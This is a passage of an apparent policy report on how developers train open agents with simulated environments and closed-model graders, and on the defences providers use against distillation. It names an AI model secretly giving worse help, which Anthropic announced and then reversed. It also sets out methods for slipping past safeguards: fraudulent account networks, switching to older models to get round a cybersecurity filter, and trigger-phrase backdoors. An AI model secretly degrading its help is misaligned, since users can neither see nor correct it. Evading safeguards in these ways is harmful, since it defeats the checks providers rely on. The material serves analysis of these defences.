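*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, for all these roles. Its method, TRUSTEE, starts from a collection of tool descriptions, such as weather and shopping services. The tools don't have to work, because the model generates their replies.

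For each task, the method draws a few tools at random and has Qwen3-8B generate a user, the user's goal, an opening message and a list of the tools a good agent would call. The student receives only the message and the available tools. Qwen3-8B then simulates the user and the tools, with the goal in its instructions. At the end, it grades the conversation as 1 if the student met every criterion, 0 if it met most of them and −1 otherwise.

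TRUSTEE also adjusts the difficulty as the student improves. It sets a difficulty level between 1 and 100, raising it by three points when a batch's average reward exceeds 0.5 and lowering it by three when the average drops below 0. At higher levels, the student gets more tools, vaguer requests, longer conversations and less guidance, and the grader applies more criteria.

Tang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 students and compared them with students from methods that used closed models to build environments. The results below, in percent, are for the 8-billion-parameter student, which started as the same model that simulated its world. The function-calling test is a newer version of the BFCLv3 benchmark.

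| Training | Function calls, single turn | Function calls, multi-turn | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench shop | τ²-bench telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 39.9 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 15.8 |
| Agent World Model | 87.5 | 39.8 | 30.0 | 36.8 | 12.3 |
| EnvScaler | 87.4 | 44.5 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 8.8 |
| TRUSTEE | 89.7 | 46.4 | 26.0 | 45.6 | 17.5 |

TRUSTEE did best on everything except airline tasks. Its most convincing gain was on multi-turn function calls, where the trained student completed about 52 more tasks out of 800 than before. Judging by its percentages, τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks and 114 in each of the other two parts, so the student completed only one more airline task, and three and two more tasks in the other parts. With the 4-billion-parameter student, TRUSTEE was well ahead on telecom (16.7%, against 10.5% for EnvScaler), but EnvScaler did better on multi-turn function calls,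 airline tasks and shop tasks.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other methods. EnvScaler's student skipped the imitation stage that normally comes before RL in that method, although it trained for 163 hours, compared with 26 for TRUSTEE's. Tang and colleagues tested the released Agent World Model student with ordinary function calls, but it had been trained with that project's tool wrapper.

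That change of format also casts doubt on Agent World Model's own results. When calls went through the wrapper, training raised the 8-billion-parameter student's score on the simplest function calls from 59.6% to 80.4%. With ordinary calls, the untrained model scores 87.8% and the trained one 87.5%. Much of the improvement on that part of the test therefore seems to have come from the student getting used to the wrapper, and the students may have learned less from GPT-5's environments than they appeared to in the original results.

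Tang and colleagues also tried a much larger open model, Qwen3.5-397B, as the simulator. The small simulator produced the better student in seven of nine comparisons. They suggest that compressing the large model to save memory may have hurt it. They had also tuned the method's many settings with the small simulator, which may have given it an advantage.

Training design seems to have mattered more than simulator size. Fixing the difficulty at its highest level from the start, instead of raising it during training, removed three-quarters of the 8-billion-parameter student's gain on multi-turn function calls, leaving its score at 41.5%. This may help explain why students in Agent World Model did poorly when GPT-5, a far stronger model, simulated their tools without a difficulty schedule.

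They didn't test a closed model because of the cost. Each run needs about 100 million tokens from the simulator. At Thompson's figure of $30 per million written tokens for OpenAI's Sol, a run would cost about $3,000, plus the cost of reading the conversations. A company could easily afford this experiment, and it would answer much of the question for simple tasks.

TRUSTEE's tasks are very simple. Each takes one to three tool calls, with at most ten tools to choose from. Those tools mostly look things up, whereas Mei Davis's return changes the shop's database. Tang and colleagues write that they don't know whether a model can reliably simulate tools that change data, and that a small model may not produce complex tasks or accurate rewards for long conversations. Open models also need to be used carefully as simulated customers, because an unmodified one made the student worse in Gao and colleagues'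 experiment.

### A simulator that learns from real software

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model specifically to simulate software. It learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments, including command lines, phones, websites and search engines. Given the interaction history and an action, it has to predict the real software's reply.

On a benchmark of 2,170 such predictions, the larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The same base model scored 54.7 before this training, and four general-purpose open models from other Chinese developers scored between 46.1 and 53.4. Without training for this task, all of these open models trailed GPT-5.4.

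*Qwen-AgentWorld* also measures how simulators affect the students trained with them. One student practised in 4,000 simulated office and coding environments. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as the simulator, the student's scores on two tests of everyday computer work barely changed, from 65.4 to 66.7 and from 47.9 to 47.8. With the specialised simulator, they rose to 69.7 and 55.0. In another experiment, students that practised with simulated search results scored 50.3% on search tasks, compared with 45.6% for students that used a live search engine.

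Simulator quality clearly mattered here, unlike in TRUSTEE, perhaps because these tasks run for up to 50 turns. But the developers didn't need a stronger model to supply the right answers, because the software supplied them. An open developer with enough servers can collect this kind of data without anyone's permission. It is harder to train task generators and graders this way, because software can't check whether a task is worth practising or a report is well argued.

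### What open developers disclose

The leading open developers describe their training methods only in broad terms, so outsiders can't see how much they rely on closed models to write tasks, grade rollouts and play users. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reviewed the technical reports for Qwen3, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, LongCat and MiniMax M2, and found that synthetic data forms the core of agentic RL in all of them. None of the developers released that data or described in detail how they made it. The comparison doesn't cover Z.ai's GLM models.

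Moonshot's report on *Kimi K2* (2025) describes large-scale synthesis of agent data and RL in real and synthetic environments. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on that report, the pipeline generates tool specifications, then agents and tasks, then simulated trajectories. It combines a tool simulator with sandboxes that run real code. Moonshot does name the grader for work that code can't check, such as creative writing. The model compares pairs of its own answers against rubrics.

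*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on the newer Kimi K3, describes agentic RL in 51 million small virtual machines and notes that Moonshot has published the software that runs them. These details cover the training environment but don't show where the tasks came from.

DeepSeek reported thousands of executable environments for V3.2, but Wang and colleagues note that it released neither the environments nor the pipeline that made them. For V4, VESSL AI's table lists the model itself as the grader. Alibaba has also described an environment pipeline without releasing it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* names GPT-5.2 as the judge for its benchmark, which played no part in training. It describes the model that wrote the reasoning examples for the supervised stage only as "a general-purpose reasoning model", and it doesn't name the language model that set most of the reward.

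Chinese models also fill these roles for smaller students in work outside the developers' own reports. *Agent-R²* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to produce documents and spreadsheets, and uses Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus to grade the finished files against a rubric. Chinese developers can use a model like this whatever American companies decide, even if its developer sells access only through an API.

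The missing details don't reveal much about which developers rely on other companies' models. A developer that had Claude write its tasks in breach of Anthropic's terms would have good reason to leave them out, but so would one that had built an excellent pipeline of its own and didn't want competitors to copy it. The descriptions can't confirm or refute Anthropic's claims about Moonshot and DeepSeek.

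*K2-Horizon* (2026) shows that a developer can disclose much more. It describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which are unrelated to Kimi K2. The university released the code for every data pipeline, which it calls "the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose". The largest model ranks first or second on most agent and coding tests against four other open models, including GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3. Other researchers could run the experiment missing from the generator comparison by rerunning the university's pipelines with a different model writing the tasks and training a student on each version.

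### The edge on the hardest tasks

CNAS's argument for closed graders is about hard tasks, but most of the tests above use fairly easy ones. On average, the best open model is close to the closed ones. Kimi K3 scores 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It is 2.8 points behind Claude Fable 5, 1.8 behind GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

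The gap is much larger on long tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a multi-step cyberattack scenario that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. A small difference in per-step reliability can produce a gap this large. In a hypothetical 30-step task, a model that gets each step right 98.5% of the time would finish about 64% of its attempts, but at 92.6% it would finish 10%. The closed models ran with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would probably get less help from them on such a task than these results imply.

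These results measure how well models solve tasks, though, and *SWE-at-Scale* showed that a model can write tasks that stronger agents fail. A grader also doesn't have to carry out thirty steps in a row, because it can read the finished work, run code and compare several attempts. Step-by-step errors should therefore affect a grader less, except where it has to follow the whole chain of work to find the mistake, as in CNAS's example of moving a codebase to another language. Expert science may be another exception, since it is *K2-Horizon*'s main weakness and a grader with the same gap in knowledge would have trouble recognising a good answer.

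Kimi K3's lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which was released earlier the same year, also suggests that a closed model's advantage is temporary. Open developers can now get tasks from Kimi K3. Without API access, they lose only the help of the newest closed models, and how much that matters depends on the model being trained. A university group training an 8-billion-parameter agent can use Kimi K3, which is far better than the agent at almost any task, but Moonshot has no stronger open model to use when it trains Kimi K3's successor.

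Training an open agent may not require a closed frontier model. TRUSTEE improved a student with a simulator and grader no stronger than the student, and Kimi K2 graded some of its own work. But both results come from short tasks or matters of taste. Closed graders and task writers are probably hardest to replace when training the strongest open models on long, difficult work, which is also where developers disclose least.

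## Defences that act on the text a model returns

Developers of closed models and academic researchers have devised several ways to make a model's text less useful as training data. Nearly all of these methods are designed for a student model that learns by imitating the text.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. Most of the detail concerns Claude's reasoning, but some laboratories also used Claude for other work. Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, used it to write tasks, supply solutions, implement tests and judge model outputs. Xiaomi used it to judge answers and to write conversations between a developer and a model, and wanted data for both RL and supervised training. The conversations come close to user simulation, although Claude wrote the model's side too. Anthropic doesn't say how much traffic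 went to each use.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

A student model can learn a lot by copying another model's reasoning, so the APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini return the full answer but only a summary of the reasoning.

An agent also writes short notes between tool calls, such as "I'll check the order before offering a refund", and these reveal some of its reasoning. Anthropic has a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite each note of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's latest risk report on the blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic tested its defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from real use. With the defences on, these models gained clearly less on agentic coding and hacking tests, while the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the protection as "not yet highly robust" against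 people who set out to bypass it.

Fable 5.1 added a restriction called preserved thinking, which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation.

Summaries show ordinary customers less of how the model reached its answer, which makes a faulty agent harder to debug. They also benefit customers by helping to keep the model from revealing passwords and API keys it has memorised.

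Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers usually test such defences right after the student is trained on the teacher's outputs, although a serious developer would then apply RL. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, then applied RL on maths problems. For the Claude and GPT models, they could compare students trained on the full reasoning with students trained only on what the API normally returns. After RL, the two groups scored about the same.

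They argue that a flawed copy of the text can work almost as well as the original, because it only has to be good enough to produce some successes for RL to reinforce.

The experiment tested only small student models on maths. Hidden reasoning may matter more for agents, which would help explain why GPT-5.3-Codex was a poor teacher in OpenThoughts-Agent. No one outside the companies knows how well the alleged campaigns worked. Raffel (2026), in *Updates, August 2026*, notes that people who carry out such distillation rarely share details, and that their accusers are likely to exaggerate the danger.

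### Sampling that spoils the recording

A provider could also show the reasoning but choose its words so that a student learns badly from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) does this with a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student. The method finds the change to the proxy's weights that would most quickly make it worse at a chosen test, and makes a copy with a tiny change in that direction. If the damaged copy gives a word a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that word pushes the proxy towards the damaged version.

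The teacher then favours such words a little:

p_new(x) ∝ exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λ · d(x))

d(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

Here p_T(x) is the teacher's probability for the next token x, and τ is the temperature. The proxy's weights are θ, the harmful direction is g, and ε is the small step size. The setting λ controls how strongly the teacher favours harmful tokens.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "then" 40%, and d is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then". With λ at 0.5 and τ at 1, the probability of "then" rises to 52%. A reader would hardly notice one such change, but a student trained on the text copies thousands of them.

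Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, so the method had to work on a student from a different model family than the proxy. They compared it with making the teacher's word choices more random. Both methods could push the student's maths score below where it had been before training on the teacher's output, but the teacher's accuracy was then 20% with added randomness and 70% with antidistillation sampling.

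That is a much better trade-off, but paying customers also get the less accurate teacher. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of the method, which cut their teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. The students performed worse immediately after copying. After RL, those from the two weaker settings almost matched a student trained on clean text and did better than a student trained with RL but no copying. The damage lasted at the strongest setting, but that setting also made the teacher nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even the 10% loss would deter a company from using the method.

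Later work tries to reduce the harm to readers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that the text stays coherent and the change is hard to notice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026) argues that the teacher's accuracy is not enough to measure this harm, because customers also need reasoning they can read and use.

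### Rewriting the reasoning

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) edit the teacher's finished text rather than change how it chooses words. A second model rewrites the reasoning before the customer receives it, with instructions to keep the answer correct and the text coherent while making the reasoning less useful for training another model.

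In the more elaborate version, another model proposes new rewriting instructions. The researchers score each instruction by how much less accurate proxy students are when trained on the rewritten reasoning instead of the original. The scores guide the next round of proposals.

Rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, more than earlier methods did, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. More capable students lost more accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because these students learn the corrupted reasoning more thoroughly.

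Customers therefore still get correct answers, but the provider has to pay for a second model call, and anyone who reads the reasoning to check an answer sees an edited version. The students learned only by imitation, so it is unclear whether the loss would persist after RL. The results for antidistillation sampling give some reason to doubt that it would.

### Marks that a student inherits

A watermark leaves a pattern in the text that someone with a secret key can detect. It isn't meant to weaken the student. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally picks among them at random. With the watermark, the key and the preceding few words determine the pick. Over a long passage, the choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

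Anthropic found in its own tests that the watermark had no effect on quality. It introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and doesn't present it as a defence against imitation.

However, a student model trained on marked text can pick up the pattern. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that testers can use this to tell with high confidence whether a model has trained on another's marked outputs. Later work, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), reports a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when no more than 5% of the fine-tuning data was marked, meaning that a pattern that strong would appear in about one in 100,000 tests of models that had never seen marked text. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized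 Knowledge Distillation?*, cite p-values below 10⁻³⁰, even when the test prompts are unrelated to the training data.

A student model picks up an ordinary watermark by accident. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) instead uses a proxy student to find the tokens that would make the mark easiest to detect after training. In tests on maths, dialogue and code, this method gave stronger detection than earlier ones for the same loss of quality, even when the student's architecture was unknown. Ma and colleagues can also rewrite reasoning so that a student learns to give a particular response to a trigger phrase. It then takes only a few queries to identify the student, with almost no false alarms.

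### What is left for tasks, customers and verdicts

All of these methods have much less to act on when the frontier model does one of the hybrid jobs.

| Defence | Recorded attempts | Tasks and environments | Customer's messages | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised reasoning | Loses the working | Code and tasks arrive whole | Messages arrive whole | Score arrives; the reasons may not |
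| Antidistillation sampling | Teaches the student badly | May break the code | May garble the customer | May change some scores |
| Rewritten reasoning | Teaches the student badly | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Text watermark | Student can inherit it | Stays in the task's text | Stays in the student's context | A number is too short to mark |

Antidistillation sampling rates each token by how a training step on it would affect the student. But the loss mask gives a weight of 0 to the messages from Mei Davis, the simulated customer, and to the store policy and the database's replies, so the student never trains on them. Words chosen to mislead an imitator only make the customer's messages slightly odd.

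Hiding the reasoning has even less effect on these jobs, because a working shop or a verdict of 1 or 0 is just as usable without it.

A provider can't alter code much, because customers need it to run. Anthropic says its watermark skips places where only one choice is correct, so code carries less of it than prose, mostly in comments and other arbitrary wording. A student model that trains in a simulated shop never reads the comments in the shop's code. It does read tool descriptions and customer messages, but training doesn't push it to reproduce them. The watermark could still expose a developer that publishes its environments, since anyone with the key could test the published descriptions and tasks.

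Closed developers that hide their models' reasoning do make one use of those models as graders harder, which is training another grader on their explanations. The Frontier Model Forum worries about this kind of explanation, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training a grader on explanations worked better than training on scores alone. However, customers can still ask for a written justification in the answer itself.

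Javaheri and colleagues reach a similar view of reward models. They suggest that providers would need to examine many related requests together, because a single request for a score looks harmless.

### The cloned cold start

Most hybrid recipes begin by having the student copy some demonstrations, and these defences do apply to that stage. The effect could be large for a weak student, like the one in OpenThoughts-Agent that gained almost nothing from RL unless it had copied demonstrations first. If a provider could ruin the demonstrations, the later tasks and verdicts would be of little use to such a student.

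To ruin a cold start, though, the defence has to keep the student from succeeding at all, because RL can make up for a lower score, as it did for the students that had copied mildly spoiled reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues trained their students on maths, where RL alone already worked fairly well. Nobody has run the same test on an agent that can barely operate its tools, where the damage from spoiled demonstrations might last longer.

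The developer can also train the student to imitate an open model for the cold start, and use the closed model only to generate tasks and grade results. The student would then carry no watermark from the closed model. The defence works best against a developer that wants to use one closed model for everything, as some of the laboratories in Anthropic's report apparently did.

### Worse answers for suspected accounts

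A provider could try to harm the hybrid route directly by returning wrong verdicts or faulty tests to accounts it suspects. Random errors would only slow the student's learning, not turn it in the wrong direction. If the provider reversed one verdict in ten at random, a good rollout would pass 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, so the average difference in reward would shrink from 1 to 0.8 but still favour the good rollout.

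Consistent errors would do more damage, for example if the shop's checking code always accepted refunds to the wrong card. The developer might not suspect anything, because GPT-5's environments already contain many accidental bugs. But filtering out accidental bugs would also catch some deliberate ones.

The main obstacle is the harm to honest customers. A real shop might use Claude to check its support agent, and its requests would look much like those of a developer training a student model. If the provider mistook the shop for such a developer and altered Claude's replies, the shop would let bad refunds through without knowing why.

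Anthropic came close to this policy in June 2026. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote in the system card that the model would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, and that users wouldn't be told. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the outcry that followed, in which Lambert called the policy "appalling". Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. The company apologised, saying "We made the wrong trade-off" (quoted in WinBuzzer, 2026).

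The silent policy covered help with building models. Fable's separate filter for distillation was visible from the start, according to the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. The post gives the best argument for silence, which is that a visible refusal shows people which requests the filter catches and so helps them find ones it misses. But the post also explains that honest users can't report mistakes they can't see, so the provider loses complaints that would help it improve the filter. Understanding AI found that one of Fable's visible filters mistakenly flagged even the simple question "What is protein?"

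Under the revised policy in Anthropic's system card, users can see when the filters for distillation and frontier development act. In the Claude apps, an older model answers instead, and the app tells the user which one. In the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the customer has chosen a fallback.

A filter that refuses a whole subject can stop a developer from using the model to generate tasks, simulate users or grade answers on that subject. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to use Fable to improve its models' hacking skills and gave up because of Fable's cybersecurity filter. Z.ai then turned to a rival's model for solutions and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which had weaker safeguards, mainly to grade them.

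### Scores that carry a signal

A watermark cannot fit in a single score but might be spread across thousands of them. Several studies from 2026 suggest that a judge can pass on preferences unrelated to the work it is judging.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that biased judges could pass their traits to a neutral student just by choosing between pairs of answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied a related method that uses a model to select existing preference pairs that fit a hidden instruction. Training on the selected pairs strengthened the intended trait in five students, four of them unrelated to the selecting model. But a provider that only returns verdicts can't choose which answers the developer trains on.

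*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested the case closest to the hybrid route. Student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that had been made to prefer one animal, such as elephants, scored the lists. The students were trained on these scores with GRPO, without any text from the judge. In 17 of 46 valid settings, they shifted detectably towards the judge's animal, compared with students whose judge preferred a different one.

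The shifts were small: a medium-sized one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several settings the students' actual answers stayed the same. The judge was usually a copy of the student's own starting model, and its reward was a finely graded probability. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family. A closed model that grades an open student normally belongs to another family, so it probably won't shift the student much by accident.

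*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates how a provider could leave a trace on purpose. The provider chooses features of an answer that can take either of two forms, such as whether it ends with "So" or "Therefore", or whether a program works from the top down or the bottom up, and records which form it will favour for each. The grader scores the answer out of 100 in the usual way. If the score is at least 60, the grader then adds 5 points for the favoured form or takes off 5 for the other.

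GRPO can turn these few points into a strong signal. Suppose four answers deserve 80, but the two that end with "So" get 85 and the two that end with "Therefore" get 75. The mean is 80 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The student would get the same advantages if two answers had succeeded and two had failed. When the answers differ a lot in quality, the mark matters much less, and it cannot reverse a difference of more than 10 points.

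Li and colleagues trained three students with three graders each, using four features at once. The graders included the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In all nine combinations, the students agreed with the recorded preferences more than students trained on unmarked scores did, by 7.6 to 15.4 points. Their accuracy didn't fall, and rose by up to 1.1 points. The students also showed the preferences on maths and coding tests that weren't part of the training.

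To identify a marked student, the provider asks it a set of questions (around 400 were enough) and compares its habits with those of 100 similar models trained without the mark. All eight marked students that the researchers tested this way stood out from every model in their comparison group, and the test wrongly flagged none of 40 models from other families.

This is the best evidence that a defence can work when the model is used as a grader, though the defence only identifies the student and does not weaken it. The students answered maths and coding questions, and none was an agent. Li and colleagues put the preferences in the grader's instructions, which the customer writes on an ordinary API. A provider would have to recognise grading requests and add the preferences itself, or build them into the model, which Li and colleagues propose as future work. If the provider applied the preferences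 to every customer's scores, honest customers would get scores that were off by up to 5 points.

The method also needs a scoring scale fine enough to allow small changes. Agent World Model uses three reward levels, so a provider could mark its rewards only by changing some of the verdicts. If a developer has a closed model write the checking code and then runs that code itself, the provider has no verdicts to mark.

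## Traffic detection, contract terms and government measures

A closed developer can refuse to supply verdicts or working shop databases to customers who are training rival models, though it can do little to spoil the ones it does supply. To refuse, it must first identify those customers. It can also rely on contracts and governments to deter them.

### How Anthropic traced the 2026 campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories it accused in February bought access through resellers. The resellers ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, spread across Anthropic's API and the cloud companies that offer Claude. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

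Some of the evidence came from the prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, which suggested that one operator was splitting a large job between them. Anthropic used metadata, the technical details that accompany each request, to trace the accounts to individual researchers. Metadata from another group of accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked its timing against MiniMax's public product plans. In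 some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

These methods did catch DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, since Anthropic found rubric grading in DeepSeek's traffic. But Anthropic doesn't say that the grading requests led to the detection. DeepSeek's requests for written-out reasoning may have led to it instead, since Anthropic has built a detector for those. Shared payments and synchronised timing are signs that someone is hiding a large operation. A university in Europe or the United States that grades rollouts from one account in its own name would show neither.

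Spreading the work over many accounts also makes each one look ordinary to a provider that examines accounts separately. The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba came from almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, according to SCSP. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed for three tasks in Agent World Model. The accounts in use on a given day probably sent more, because some would have replaced others.

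### How much traffic each job produces

The four jobs produce very different amounts of traffic. This table uses the Agent World Model run of 98,304 rollouts and the run of 20 million rollouts that Lambert recalled. It assumes ten messages from the simulated customer per conversation, 20 messages per recorded attempt, and one request for each stage of writing an environment.

| Job | Requests for the small run | Requests for the large run | When they arrive |
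|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 1,000 environments | about 15,000 | about 15,000 | Before training |
| Grading every rollout once | 98,304 | 20 million | Throughout training |
| Playing the customer | about 980,000 | 200 million | Throughout training |
| Recording 100,000 attempts to copy | 2 million | 2 million | Before training |

Writing environments takes by far the fewest requests, and the number doesn't grow with the length of the run. The total is also well below that of the smallest campaigns companies have reported. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, and Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. At 15 requests per environment, DeepSeek's traffic would have covered 10,000 environments, so a developer that wanted a very large collection might attract attention. One that wanted a thousand could plausibly generate them through a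 single business account in a few days.

Simulating customers for the large run would take about seven times as many exchanges as the largest campaign Anthropic has alleged. A developer would struggle to hide that much traffic, which would also cause delays and expense.

Grading and simulation requests are also more repetitive than requests to write environments. In Agent World Model, the grader receives each task and its criteria 16 times in a training step, and only the student's attempt and its results change. In Zhao and colleagues' training runs, GPT-4o received each customer's brief about 200 times. Requests to write environments share a template too, but one may be for a booking site and the next for a bank or a shop. Each reads like an ordinary software job that involves designing a database and writing some Python and a few tests.

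If a provider closes a developer's account halfway through a training run, the developer can keep using any environments it has already downloaded. But if the run depends on the provider's model for grades or simulated customer messages, the developer has to stop or switch to another model.

### Telling training from testing

Companies that never train a model also send repetitive grading and simulation requests. Suppose a shop has built a support agent on an ordinary commercial model and wants to test it before each update. If it ran each of τ²-bench's 278 tasks four times, with a closed model playing the customer, each test would produce 1,112 conversations. Running the test every night for 30 nights would produce 33,360, about as many as Zhao and colleagues used to train a student model.

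The two sets of requests could look almost identical. In both, the same customers return repeatedly with the same complaints, and the agent's replies change as its developer improves it. The difference is whether the developer uses the results to adjust a model's weights, which happens on the developer's own computers. The description of *Latent.Space x Interconnects x Ahead of AI Substack Live*, a Latent Space broadcast with Lambert and the engineer Sebastian Raschka, states more generally that API traffic "cannot easily reveal training intent".

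A provider could look for weaker clues that a customer is training an agent. Training tends to produce a large burst of requests as each batch of rollouts finishes, and the student may fail in ways that no company would tolerate in a product. But a company comparing several agents before choosing one would also send bursts of requests, some about very bad agents, and a shop that has a model check every real conversation for mistakes would send grading requests steadily for years.

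So a provider that relied on content alone would either miss many training runs or block honest customers. This is probably why so much of Anthropic's evidence concerns identity and coordination. The company has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Knowing who a customer is helps a provider judge the purpose of requests when their content doesn't reveal it, although an honest laboratory still has to say what it is doing.

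### What the contracts forbid

Contracts don't have the same difficulty with definitions, because a company can forbid a purpose without being able to observe it. All three leading American companies do so. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* restrict what customers may use the service for, while the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* restricts what they may do with the output.

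| Company | What the customer may not use | For what purpose | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output | To develop AI models that compete with its products and services | Some classifiers; fine-tuning through OpenAI's own services |
| Anthropic | The services | To build a competing product or service, including by training competing models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
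| Google | The services | To develop models that compete with the services | None |

The tracking site ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's current agreement to January 2026, and Reuters described the same restriction on output in November. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) supplement the agreement and override it where the two conflict, but they contain no rule about competing models, so the restriction still applies. The 2024 version of Google's terms already banned developing competing models.

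On a plain reading, all of these clauses cover the hybrid route, even with the loss mask. OpenAI defines output as whatever its services return in response to the customer's input, which includes a score of 1 or 0, a set of tests and a message from the simulated user Mei Davis. Its clause bans using output to "develop" a competing model, and a developer who rewards a student with GPT's scores does that even if the student never sees them. Anthropic's and Google's clauses forbid using the service for this purpose at all, whatever the model returns.

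Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is less clear. Its list of forbidden uses includes using outputs as "training targets for models", which describes cloning exactly, but the article doesn't mention scores, tests or simulated users. A developer's argument that the phrase leaves out customer messages and verdicts looks weak, because the article presents the list as examples and the contract's wording is broader.

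A stronger defence would be that the student model doesn't compete, though none of the three clauses defines when one model competes with another. Anthropic's article allows customers to train summarisation tools, search tools and specialised classifiers, but forbids training general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. A small agent that only handles returns for one shop has little in common with Claude as a product, but it generates open-ended text. An open 8-billion-parameter agent trained on a thousand services is closer to a rival, though few of Claude's customers would switch to it.

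OpenAI lets customers use its output to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, provided they don't distribute or sell the model. A grader that labels rollouts as successes or failures might qualify for this exception. A developer could train such a grader on GPT's verdicts, keep it private, and then use it to train an agent for release. OpenAI could reply that the developer had still used its output, indirectly, to develop a competing model, though its ban on doing so has no wording on indirect use.

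The contracts bind only the customer. If a university has GPT-5 write a thousand environments and publishes them, a company that downloads them hasn't agreed to OpenAI's terms. Anthropic addresses part of this problem by forbidding customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing model, but that rule, too, binds only the customer. Tasks and environments are much easier to pass on in this way than grades, because anyone can train any model on a published environment, while a grade applies to one attempt by one model.

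### What happens to a customer who breaks them

Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the rule on competing models, and it promises only to make reasonable efforts to give notice. OpenAI can also suspend access, without warning if necessary. Suing for damages may be less attractive, because both contracts generally limit what one side can owe the other to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. Those fees may be small, since a thousand environments cost Wang and colleagues at most about $770. OpenAI's limit doesn't apply to wilful misconduct.

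Either company can ask for an order to stop the misuse, but both contracts send most disputes to private arbitration. Unless someone publishes the decisions, other developers won't learn how an arbitrator reads "compete" or whether a bare score counts as output.

Stricter verification of educational accounts is one measure that academic users will notice directly. Research groups often name the closed models they used, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-5 and Shao and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, so a provider can find these groups without studying traffic. Publication alone doesn't show whether a group had permission or whether the provider would regard a small research model as a competitor.

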